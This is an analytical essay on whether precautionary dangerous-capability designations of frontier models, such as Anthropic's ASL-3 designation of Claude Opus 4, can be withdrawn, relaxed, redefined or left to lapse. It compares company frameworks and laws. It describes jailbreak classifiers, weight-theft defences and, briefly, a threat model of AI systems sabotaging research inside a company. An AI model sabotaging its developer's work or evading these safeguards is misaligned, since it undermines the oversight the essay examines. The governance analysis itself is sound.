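# Whether precautionary capability designations of AI models can be reversed or downgraded

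## Precautionary designations and the promise to review them

Companies that build frontier models, the most advanced AI models of the day, test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. Several of these companies publish a policy, usually called a frontier safety framework, that sets out which safeguards the company will put in place when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months (Anthropic, 2026).

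When tests don't settle whether a model has reached a dangerous capability level, its developer may treat the model as though it had and apply the stronger safeguards. This is called a precautionary designation. Developers have made several since the spring of 2025, and they have explained how they decide to make one in far more detail than how one might end.

### Thresholds, safeguards and the people who decide

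A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025, contains four. Two concern AI that automates AI research, and two concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The lower weapons threshold, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and use them. CBRN-4 is the ability to substantially help a state programme with moderate resources and its own experts.

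The thresholds are described in words, and no test score is equivalent to "significant help", so somebody has to judge whether the results amount to it. The designation is that judgement, a decision to treat a model as having reached the threshold.

Safeguards are the measures that follow from a capability designation. Anthropic divides them into deployment measures, which make the model harder to misuse, and security measures, which protect the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and a thief could run them on other machines with every protection removed. Anthropic groups both kinds into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, every Anthropic model ran at ASL-2, under which the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and defends the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 must withstand persistent attempts at misuse, as well as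 theft by groups such as organised criminals and terrorists. It does not cover theft by states that target Anthropic specifically.

Test results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's full capabilities through prompting, tools or further training. Poor prompting can make a capable model look harmless. Under version 2.2, Anthropic's testers therefore assume that attackers may bypass the model's protections or steal it. They test versions without the safety training and allow for the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could use. To keep a model at ASL-2, Anthropic must also show that it is unlikely to reach a threshold even after other people improve it with widely available methods. A finding that a model is safe can become outdated as these methods improve, even if the model doesn't change, and the company treats six months of accumulated progress in them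 as sufficient reason for a new full assessment.

At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team runs the evaluations and writes a report, which a separate internal team criticises. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees compliance with the policy, then make the decision. They share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in choosing directors. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group. Both companies consult outside experts, but neither framework requires an outsider to agree before the company makes a designation.

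### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, a report on how they tested it and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 sorts the company's evaluations into two kinds. A rule-out evaluation can establish that a model is below a threshold, because a model that does badly on it lacks the ability in question. A rule-in evaluation can establish that a model has crossed the threshold. It sets a higher bar and is much harder to run, because it typically requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Most of Anthropic's evaluations are rule-out evaluations.

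A low score on a rule-out test is evidence that a model is safe, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous. A model that cannot answer questions about handling viruses will not be much use to someone trying to make a weapon. A model that answers them well may still be of little use, because that person also needs materials and practical laboratory skill. As models improve, their developers will probably lose this evidence of safety well before anyone has run the slower experiments that could show whether the models are dangerous.

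Anthropic tests models on a set of long virology tasks, built with outside biosecurity specialists, that require working through the design and laboratory steps for acquiring a dangerous virus. A score below 50 per cent rules the model out, and a score above 80 per cent counts towards ruling it in. If the score falls in between, Anthropic has to gather more evidence.

There are thus three possible states of the evidence but only two sets of safeguards. In the middle case, where Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, version 2.2 says "we will act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". A footnote adds that there may be a substantial period in which models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but Anthropic still cannot rule out the risk to its own satisfaction. A designation made under this rule therefore means only that the model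 could not be shown to be far enough below the threshold, and does not establish what the model can do.

### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied the rule on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The relevant threshold was CBRN-3, and in practice the concern was biological risk.

The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. On one of the two virology tasks it scored 0.83, taking the best of five attempts, and on the other it had a 0.72 chance of at least one success in five. Anthropic said that the first result, which was above the 80 per cent line, increased its concern, but it did not conclude from this that the model had crossed the threshold as a whole. Biosecurity specialists from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming the model, adversarially probing it for help with weapons development. They reported substantially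 increased risk in certain parts of weapons acquisition, and several outside partners told Anthropic that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before. In an uplift trial, people planning a fictional weapons acquisition did so much better with Opus 4 that Anthropic judged the result too close to its limit to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

Other results pointed the opposite way. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, below the warning level of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic put little weight on this result because human graders marked the answers and the scores varied a good deal. Every participant in the uplift trial made at least one critical error, and Deloitte's testers found that the model still made mistakes that would have stopped many real attackers. A test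 on virology questions with images no longer helped to place a model above or below the threshold, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed Anthropic's limit, which was the average score of human experts.

Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the virology tasks, which put it, like Opus 4, in the middle zone where one test was not enough to decide. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the precautionary designation, because it did worse elsewhere and trailed Opus 4. Treating the two models differently may well have been correct, but the decision relied on judgement rather than a formula, and so would any later decision to reverse a designation.

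Anthropic also had a reason for the step that had little to do with the test results. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), a report that accompanied the release, the company says it decided after launching Sonnet 3.7 to put enhanced protections on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had found them necessary by then. It wanted the protections ready before a model needed them, and it expected to improve them through use. This complicates any reversal, because a finding that Opus 4 was harmless would have removed only one reason for the safeguards.

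### What the ASL-3 safeguards consisted of

The main deployment safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that check a user's requests and Claude's answers as they appear and block a narrow range of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of forbidden, borderline and plainly acceptable exchanges. At first they covered only biological weapons. They were mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past a model's protections and so let an attacker extract a long chain of instructions. Anthropic was not concerned with single facts that anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin.

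Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower checks. Offline monitors reviewed past traffic, and outside hackers could earn rewards for reporting jailbreaks. Contractors watched public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and the company planned to retrain its classifiers against new jailbreaks within days to weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could obtain exemptions from some of the blocking.

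Anthropic reported more than 100 new security controls. Employees who need access to the weights must use a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires after a limited time. Company devices run only approved software. A more experimental measure limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because a large model's weights take up a great deal of space, the limit slows a theft and gives defenders more time to notice it. Anthropic reported that 5.2 per cent of its staff worked in security or closely related areas.

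The classifiers sometimes block legitimate questions, and they use extra computing power, an amount Anthropic described as moderate. A biologist whose questions keep getting blocked has reason to want to know whether the model really is dangerous. Anthropic could withdraw the classifiers more easily than the security rules. It could switch them off for one model and leave them on for another, but relaxing the rules on employees' laptops because one model had proved harmless would make little sense while another still needed the protection.

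### "Precautionary" and "provisional"

Anthropic described the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3 as "a precautionary, provisional action". It was precautionary because the company had not determined that the model passed the threshold, and provisional because the evaluation was unfinished. Anthropic explained that dangerous capability tests take longer as models approach a threshold. The company had, however, ruled out the need for the stricter ASL-4.

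Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it would continue to evaluate Opus 4's CBRN capabilities, and that it "may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections" if it concluded that the model had not surpassed the threshold. The accompanying report adds that Anthropic might then resume operating under ASL-2.

The word "may" leaves Anthropic free to keep the protections whatever it finds. In these statements, the company set no date for finishing the evaluation and did not say what result would settle it. The promise covers a model that has not surpassed the threshold, but under version 2.2 of the policy, a model qualifies for ASL-2 only if it is sufficiently far below the threshold. A model just below it would meet the promise's condition but not the policy's. Presumably the policy would have prevailed, making a return to ASL-2 harder than the announcement suggested.

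A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic was treating as if it had. Users faced the same filters on the day of release either way, but the difference in what Anthropic had claimed affects how the safeguards could later be lowered. A company that has only failed to show a model is safe could lower them by producing the missing evidence, whereas one that has found the model dangerous would have to retract that finding.

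### What became of the review

Anthropic does not seem to have published a conclusion on whether Opus 4 crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. A limited search found none, though a later system card or risk report could contain one. In August 2025 Anthropic released Opus 4.1, an incremental update, under ASL-3 "as a precautionary measure" and compared the decision to the one for Opus 4, which suggests that the question was still open then. The policy's public change log, updated through 26 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), has an entry on whether a later model had crossed a threshold for automated research, but none on the outcome for Opus 4.

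There is indirect evidence that Opus 4's safeguards stayed on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) identifies Sonnet 4 as the company's most capable model under ASL-2 protections alone. Opus 4 was more capable than Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own tests, especially in biology, so it cannot have been running under ASL-2 protections alone.

The closest Anthropic has come to an answer is a general passage in its February 2026 announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, which describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Anthropic wrote that its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low, but that these tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are out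 before they end. The passage does not name Opus 4. If it applies to that model, the review Anthropic promised in May 2025 reached neither of the two conclusions the company had provided for. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, so the text under which the company made its decision is no longer in force.

OpenAI has also made precautionary designations. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards at that level. In February 2026 the company made its first "High" designation in cybersecurity, for the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, again as a precaution.

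Anthropic raised the safeguards on Opus 4 because it could not prove that stronger ones were unnecessary. What would a developer have to show to lower them again, and who besides the developer would have to be convinced?

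## Four ways a designation can be undone

A designation combines a judgement about a model's abilities, a threshold to compare them with, and the safeguards that follow from the comparison. A developer can revise any of these, and what it has to show depends on which one it wants to change. It can also retire the model, which ends the designation without any revision.

### Withdrawal, relaxation, redefinition and lapse

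A developer can withdraw a designation if it finds that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic left this possibility open for Opus 4. Withdrawal requires evidence about the model, such as an uplift trial with a clear negative result, or a good reason to distrust the tests that raised the concern. The safeguards may outlast the designation. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company's policy let it deploy a model under a higher standard than it was sure the model needed, so it could have withdrawn the designation and kept the classifiers.

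Relaxation loosens the safeguards but keeps the designation. The developer still treats the model as dangerous but argues that fewer or different protections would be enough. It therefore needs evidence about the safeguards, such as how often attackers get past a classifier and how quickly monitors catch those who do. If Anthropic found that the classifier checking Opus 4's answers caught everything caught by the one checking users' requests, it could switch off the request classifier without reassessing Opus 4's virology capabilities.

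Anthropic has since limited its own freedom to do this. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the 2026 policy commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections once it reaches its chemical and biological weapons thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic may replace one measure with another if the result is at least as robust. OpenAI has kept more freedom. Under certain conditions, it may lower its safeguards after a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It would then be relaxing them because of an argument about the world, without new evidence about the safeguards.

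Redefinition changes the threshold, the risk category or the safeguard standard, so that the old designation no longer binds as it did. The model and its test results can stay the same. The developer needs an argument about the threat, such as what would-be attackers lack, which harms are severe enough to count, or who is likely to steal the weights. Such an argument can be correct, because companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had seen a model come near them, and some were bound to be in the wrong place. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records an early example. Until October 2024, a model that could copy itself and acquire resources without human help would have triggered stronger safeguards automatically. Anthropic then decided that this ability, at the level it had first considered, did not call for ASL-3, and turned the threshold into a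 checkpoint that prompts further testing.

A designation lapses when the company retires the model. The company does not have to justify the lapse, because it is making no claim about the model, the safeguards or the threat.

Evidence for one of these changes does not support another. A model might be able to help make a weapon even if no attacker has beaten its classifier, and a poor score in virology does not show that the classifier works. If a company announces lower safeguards without saying which kind of change it has made, outsiders cannot tell what evidence to ask for.

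### Cases that strain the definitions

Developers often train a smaller, cheaper model to imitate a larger one, a process called distillation. If the larger model has a designation and the smaller one tests well below the threshold, the larger model keeps its designation and the smaller one never had one, so nothing has been withdrawn. Users might still feel that the designation had been downgraded if the company moved them to the smaller model and the filters disappeared.

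Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model distilled from one that OpenAI has found to be below the "High" threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think its abilities have grown significantly. The framework has no matching rule for a model distilled from one above the threshold. OpenAI would have to decide whether the distilled model could plausibly reach the threshold, and the parent model's designation seems a good reason to think it could and to run the tests.

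The case is harder when a developer retrains a designated model to remove the dangerous ability, a technique known as unlearning. If the retrained model counts as below the threshold, withdrawing the designation would be justified, but if it counts as the same dangerous model with a new safeguard, unlearning would at most justify relaxing some of the other safeguards. OpenAI takes the second view, listing unlearning alongside refusal training among its safeguards against malicious users.

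OpenAI used to have a formal way to lower a model's risk score in such cases. Under the beta version of its framework, OpenAI (2023) scored each model's risk before and after adding protections, using the same tests. Only models with a second score of "medium" or below could be released, so a model that started at "high" could qualify if the protections lowered its score enough. In the 2025 version, OpenAI abandoned this method as flawed and told staff to test each safeguard separately. That was probably an improvement, because a model that refuses to answer and a model that knows nothing both get low scores on a capability test, but only the first becomes dangerous when somebody finds a jailbreak.

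Whether a retrained model should keep its designation depends on whether the lost ability can be recovered. If someone who stole the weights could restore it with a little further training, the security measures are still needed and the designation ought to stand. If serious efforts fail to recover it, removing the designation is better described as a withdrawal.

New tools raise the opposite problem, since they can make an unchanged model more dangerous. OpenAI treats a significant change in deployment, such as letting customers fine-tune a model or adding major features, as grounds for a new assessment if the existing reports no longer apply. A model can therefore gain a designation without any change to its weights.

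A model can't lose a designation by having its tools taken away. OpenAI's highest biological threshold, "Critical", covers a model that "can be connected to tools and equipment" and then complete the whole cycle of making a biological threat without human help. A model that meets this definition still meets it after the equipment is disconnected, because someone could reconnect it. OpenAI also lists limits on a model's tools and internet access among its safeguards against models that cause harm on their own initiative, so removing a tool adds a safeguard without changing the designation.

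The last case is a model that its developer replaces before anyone has retested it. Opus 4 comes close. Anthropic released Opus 4.1 within three months and focused the new model's main biology tests on ruling out ASL-4, the next threshold, with some additional tests at the ASL-3 level.

Releasing a successor doesn't end the older model's designation, which lapses only when the company stops running the model. Even then the lapse may be incomplete, because a company that keeps the weights still has to guard them from theft. The lapse doesn't show whether the original designation was correct. An outsider comparing lists of designated models from year to year might mistake the model's disappearance for a downgrade.

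### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

Redefinition is the only one of the four that companies have carried out repeatedly and in public, so its record is the easiest to examine. OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked risks from cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and rated each on four levels from "low" to "critical". A model was "medium" for persuasion if its content was about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper. It was "high" if it could match what OpenAI called a "country-wide change agent", and "critical" if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests.

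By early 2025 OpenAI had rated several of its models, including o1, "medium" for persuasion, the highest level at which it could release a model. It would have had to hold back a model rated one level higher until protections lowered the score to "medium".

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. It said the framework deals with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and that persuasion didn't fit. It added that many of the problems with persuasion needed society-wide solutions. OpenAI announced the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it said it would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

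OpenAI's earlier reasoning supplies a good objection. In 2023 it justified the "high" level by saying that such a model could dramatically affect elections and democratic outcomes, and it called a "critical" one a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states. A count of deaths and dollars leaves out a manipulated election, so the change resulted mostly from how harm was defined. OpenAI didn't argue that models had become less persuasive or that the earlier fears were mistaken. The argument that society must deal with persuasion is about who should act, and the harm could still be very large.

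Others have continued to make this argument about other companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, argued in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Anthropic's policy, which also has no threshold for persuasion, should cover it. He was responding to a test in which a version of Claude Opus 4.8 without safety training ran an influence campaign better than Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model overall.

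OpenAI removed no safeguards when it made the change, since "medium" had not required any special ones. The change did remove a barrier that might have blocked a later model, and it ended the commitment to measure persuasion before each major release and publish the result. The rules on political use remain, but breaking them leads to action against a user and can't stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

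The same revision abolished the "low" and "medium" levels for every category. OpenAI explained that they "were not operationally involved" in its work, which is fair, as neither level had called for extra safeguards. But without them, the public has lost a sign that the next threshold is getting closer. A "medium" model in the CBRN category gave meaningful help to people who were already experts. Under the new scheme, that model is classed as not "High", the same as a model that gives no help to anyone.

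OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a "research category", which means that it studies them but doesn't measure them at every release. The company cited physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material, and said that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. One of OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk is that the risk can be measured.

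This reason is in tension with precautionary designations, in which a company applies stronger safeguards because its tests can't settle the question. For nuclear weapons, OpenAI treated the lack of a good test as a reason to track the risk less closely. OpenAI could reply that a threshold nobody can test for protects no one, and that it still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and checks that they do. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the risk is small, and OpenAI expected nuclear risks to be much more severe than radiological ones.

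The revision also made some thresholds stricter. In 2023 a model was "critical" in cybersecurity if it could find and exploit serious unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help, which might have been impossible for any system. Since 2025 a model has qualified if it can do this in many hardened real-world critical systems. The changes in biology were mixed. The old "high" level covered a model that enabled an expert to develop any novel threat. In the new text novel threats appear only at "Critical", where the model must either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous one or, once connected to equipment, carry out the whole process of making a threat without human help.

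### The insider amendment of 14 May 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard without changing the capability threshold. The standard sets out which thieves the company must be able to stop. Until 14 May, the only insiders explicitly excluded from that requirement were highly sophisticated ones controlled by a state. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic's public page called the amendment "a minor revision" to a footnote. Eight days after the change, Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model it applied the standard to.

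Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's change log. It argued that the danger behind the CBRN-3 threshold comes from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. Employees add little to the overall risk, it said, because few of them could steal the weights. For its threshold on automated AI research, Anthropic argued that the threat was sabotage by AI systems inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on stolen weights.

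Critics objected that Anthropic had weakened the requirement just before it had to meet it. They also thought the excluded group might be larger than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because it seemed to include anyone with access to systems that process the weights. One worried that it included employees of the companies that supply Anthropic's computing power.

Anthropic's argument is at least of the right kind, because it concerns the threat. Its weakness is that it infers a small risk from the small number of people who could steal the weights. That number affects how likely a theft is, but the damage depends on what the thief does next, and one person who posted the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. To complete the argument, Anthropic would have to show that this is much less likely than a universal jailbreak. It may well be, but the change log contains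 no estimate, nor any new finding about insiders that would explain why the company made the change that month.

The amendment's practical effect is unclear. Anthropic kept its controls against ordinary insider theft, including the rule that a second person must approve access to the weights, and it announced no reduction in security. But it no longer had to claim that these controls would stop a skilled employee with legitimate access. The change log doesn't show whether the controls already met the earlier wording. If they did, the amendment was unnecessary. If they didn't, Anthropic could not have released Opus 4 under the old standard on 22 May without breaking its own policy.

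### The novel-weapons threshold of May 2026

A year later, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The policy that took effect in February 2026 separates these from known weapons. Under the old wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help threat actors (for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing) make and use weapons with the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19.

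Since 26 May 2026, a model has had to be able to substitute for the scarce human expertise that Anthropic considers the main barrier to developing such weapons. Anthropic's test is whether a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs could use the model to design and deploy a weapon from start to finish, when it would otherwise have needed one of a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a team that has only the best AI models of 2023. The harm must be at least comparable to that of COVID-19.

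Anthropic said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Two days after it took effect, Anthropic printed the two versions side by side in the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 and described the change as a clarification of what it had always intended. It added that its past arguments for placing models below the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

Mowshowitz discussed the change under the heading "Move That Goalpost". He thought the new threshold was strictly harder to cross and therefore weakened the policy, and he objected to the word "clarification" because the policy itself refers to a revision. He doubted that a shortage of elite virologists is the only barrier that matters, since many smaller obstacles together also stop attackers. He thought a well-funded state might succeed with second-tier virologists. It is also not obvious that a model must cover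 every step to be dangerous. He accepted that someone could reasonably prefer the new position, and objected mainly to how Anthropic had presented it.

He is right that the change is a revision, but "strictly harder" goes too far. A model must now give more help to cross the threshold, but the minimum harm that counts has dropped from far worse than COVID-19 to roughly equal to it. A model that could replace the specialist on a weapon of about that severity would cross the new threshold and might not have crossed the old one. A model that saved an expert team a year of work but could not replace the specialist might have crossed the old threshold and would not cross the new one. Models will probably be able to save a team that much time before they can replace the specialist, so in practice the change is likely to delay a designation.

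*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a model's failure to reach the new threshold doesn't show whether it reached the old one, which is a logical problem for Anthropic's reassurance. Anthropic reasons only from the old wording to the new, as one would expect if the new wording were harder to meet.

Anthropic had a partial answer for Opus 4.8, because the model was less capable overall than Mythos Preview, which the company had assessed under the old wording. But the same author noted that Opus 4.8 had beaten Mythos Preview on two relevant tests, one on evading the screening of synthetic DNA orders and one on predicting how RNA sequences behave. Anthropic discounted both results. As Mowshowitz understood it, Opus 4.8 had not crossed the old threshold either.

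If that's correct, the revision undid no designation. It affects later models, because Anthropic must extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses if a model crosses the threshold. The new wording is more specific than the old phrase "significantly help", since it names the team, the obstacle and the AI models to compare against. But a trial to show that a model can replace one of a few hundred specialists would be extremely difficult to run, so in practice nobody may be able to show that a model has crossed the threshold.

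### Better thresholds and convenient ones

Both of Anthropic's changes came within days of a release, and critics usually cite such timing as evidence of bad faith. It's weaker evidence than it looks, because a company finds out that a threshold is badly drawn when a model gets close to it. Justified revisions and merely convenient ones therefore tend to come at the same time. A change made just before a release should still need a stronger justification.

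Judging the same model by both wordings and publishing both results would be more informative. If the results agree, the revision has made no difference so far. If they differ, the new wording has had the effect of a withdrawal without the evidence about the model that a withdrawal needs. Anthropic could have done this for Opus 4.8 with little extra work, since it already had the test results. For Opus 4, it could have reported whether its controls met the insider standard that applied the week before. Mowshowitz similarly hoped that Anthropic would say explicitly if Opus 4.8 crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

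It also helps if the company describes a case that the new wording decides differently. Anthropic did so in July 2026, when it revised its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic stated that it would not regard the threshold as crossed if progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown from other causes, since the trend might continue without speeding up. That narrows the threshold, and readers can dispute it more precisely than they can the phrase "better track the threat model of concern."

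Some reasons for loosening a policy concern the company more than the threat. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. It argued that the shorter interval led to rushed work, which may be true, but that argument is about what its staff could manage. In its current policy, Anthropic promises to try not to make the goals in its safety roadmap, a public list of planned improvements, less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them, but it makes no such promise about thresholds.

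A revision that makes things harder for the company is some evidence of good faith, and OpenAI's lower threshold for "Critical" cybersecurity is the clearest example here. But it doesn't show that the other revisions in the package were made in good faith, because a company could tighten a threshold that none of its models was near and loosen the one that its next model was about to cross.

*Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a May 2025 article by the journalist Garrison Lovely, reported that Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson denied that the company could change its policy at any time, saying that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer must propose a change and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely argued that any change important enough to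 require that procedure should also be clearly flagged to the public.

At OpenAI, changes to the framework go through the same process as designations. The 2023 framework also required the team proposing a change to submit a summary of the evidence for and against it. The 2025 framework has no such requirement. OpenAI never promised to publish those summaries, but one on persuasion would have shown what evidence the company saw for keeping it.

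## What company frameworks and laws say about reassessment

Most of the documents that govern frontier models contain no rule that allows a developer to lower a designation. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set out when they will retest a model and how they will raise its safeguards, but neither has published an exit criterion, a condition stated in advance under which a designation would end. The European Union's AI Act provides a procedure for ending a designation, but its designations differ from the companies', and the procedure does not cover most frontier models.

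The table compares the texts on five questions. It also covers Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act) and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models that New York's RAISE Act largely follows.

| Text | What triggers a review? | Can the result be lower? | Who decides? | On what evidence? | What must the developer or regulator publish? |
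|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | A large jump in ability, six months of better elicitation, or the Responsible Scaling Officer's discretion | Only by implication | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A four-part case that the model is far enough below the threshold | Summaries when it deploys a model |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for much more capable models | No rule for designations; weapons safeguards must stay equally or more robust | The same two people; also the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if marginal risk is central | Evaluations and written argument, with no fixed tests | Noteworthy changes to safeguards, usually in the next Risk Report |
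| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A deployment that existing reports don't cover, or signs that safeguards are failing | No rule for designations; safeguards may fall after a rival's less protected release | Company leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Automated tests, deeper studies and overall judgement | Test results and safeguards at major deployments |
| Google DeepMind, versions 3.0 and 3.1 | An alert from early warning tests, or new findings after release | No stated rule | A company governance body | A safety case | Aims to inform governments of serious risks it hasn't mitigated |
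| EU AI Act, Article 52(5) | The provider's request, six months after designation at the earliest | Yes | European Commission | Objective, detailed and new reasons | An up-to-date list of designated models |
| EU Code of Practice | Signs that the risk assessment no longer holds, plus a six-monthly update for the most capable models | No stated rule | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office | An updated report on the model | A summary, where needed to manage the risk |
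| California's SB 53 | A yearly review of the framework | No stated rule | The developer | Whatever its own framework requires | A changed framework and the reasons, within 30 days |

### Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was in force when the company designated Claude Opus 4 and promised to keep evaluating it. It required a short preliminary assessment of new models, and of existing ones "as needed", to determine whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through the full set of tests. A model counted as notably more capable if its results had improved as much as they would have with four times the training compute, or if six months of progress in elicitation had accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order a full assessment at any time. If none of these conditions held, Anthropic didn't have to test further.

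The two automatic triggers detect a rise in ability, so evidence that a model was weaker than Anthropic had feared would have set off neither. Only the officer's discretion covered that case. Progress in elicitation might have prompted a new assessment of Opus 4 around November 2025, but the stated purpose of the assessment was to decide whether ASL-2 "remains appropriate", which assumes the model is still at ASL-2. If the model passed, Anthropic would "continue to apply" that standard. It seems these clauses were written without considering a model that might return to ASL-2.

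The policy did allow a return by implication. Anthropic could deploy a model under ASL-2 if the model was far enough from the thresholds, and this condition made no reference to the model's history. To meet it, the company had to make a four-part case:

- It had mapped the likeliest and most damaging ways to misuse the model and had not left out a substantial one.
- Its tests gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and a low score didn't simply reflect a fault in the test.
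- Researchers with the resources of a realistic attacker couldn't get sufficiently useful results out of the model.
- It had forecast, at least informally, how much further training and elicitation would improve the results before the next round of tests.

A new model had to meet the same requirements to stay at ASL-2, so under the written rules removing a designation was no harder than avoiding one. But a company that makes a precautionary designation has just failed to show that the model meets those requirements, and to remove the designation it would have to show this later for the same model.

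It is unclear how far below the threshold a model had to be. The main text required it to be "sufficiently below", but a footnote apparently allowed a model "just barely below" to stay at ASL-2 while the Responsible Scaling Officer limited further training until the stronger measures were ready. If Anthropic had applied the footnote to Opus 4, returning it to ASL-2 would have been easier than the main text suggests.

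Anthropic undertook to notify a US government body if a model needed more than ASL-2, but not if a model stopped needing more than ASL-2. It planned to publish summaries of its capability and safeguards reports when it deployed a model, which would not clearly cover a change to a model already in use. It also planned to describe, where possible, the test results that would indicate a model was "no longer safe to store" under ASL-2. It did not commit to publishing an exit criterion, meaning the results that would indicate a model was safe to store under ASL-2.

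Anthropic did write a condition for lifting its most drastic restriction. If it couldn't put ASL-3 safeguards or adequate interim measures in place, it would withdraw the model and substitute one below the threshold. It could bring the model back once it met the ASL-3 deployment standard. This condition was easier to write than an exit criterion for a designation, because Anthropic can build better safeguards but can't decide what a model turns out to be capable of.

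Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year, "to re-affirm their suitability". Such a review could in principle find a safeguard excessive. Anthropic activated the safeguards with Opus 4 in May 2025, so the first yearly review was due by about May 2026. By then Anthropic had rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 does not include the yearly re-approval.

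### What "equally or more robust" allows

In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced the old triggers with a Risk Report published every three to six months, which covers every publicly available model and some that Anthropic uses only internally. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It also publishes one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models it has covered before. For each threat, the Risk Report must discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant threshold.

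This makes a downgrade more likely to be considered than under version 2.2, because an old model is discussed even if nothing about it has changed. But Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, so a particular model may never get a finding of its own. Version 3.4 also doesn't repeat the rule that Anthropic must act as though a model has crossed a threshold when it can't show otherwise. The company now has to state what it believes and why. Making or ending a precautionary designation would therefore depend on Anthropic's judgement, without a written rule behind it.

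It is also less clear now which protections would apply to a model that left ASL-3. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed the ASL-2 requirements, but the current version does not. Anthropic now uses the levels only to describe protections it already maintains, because it found lists of controls for future models too rigid. It can still run a weaker model under ASL-2 protections.

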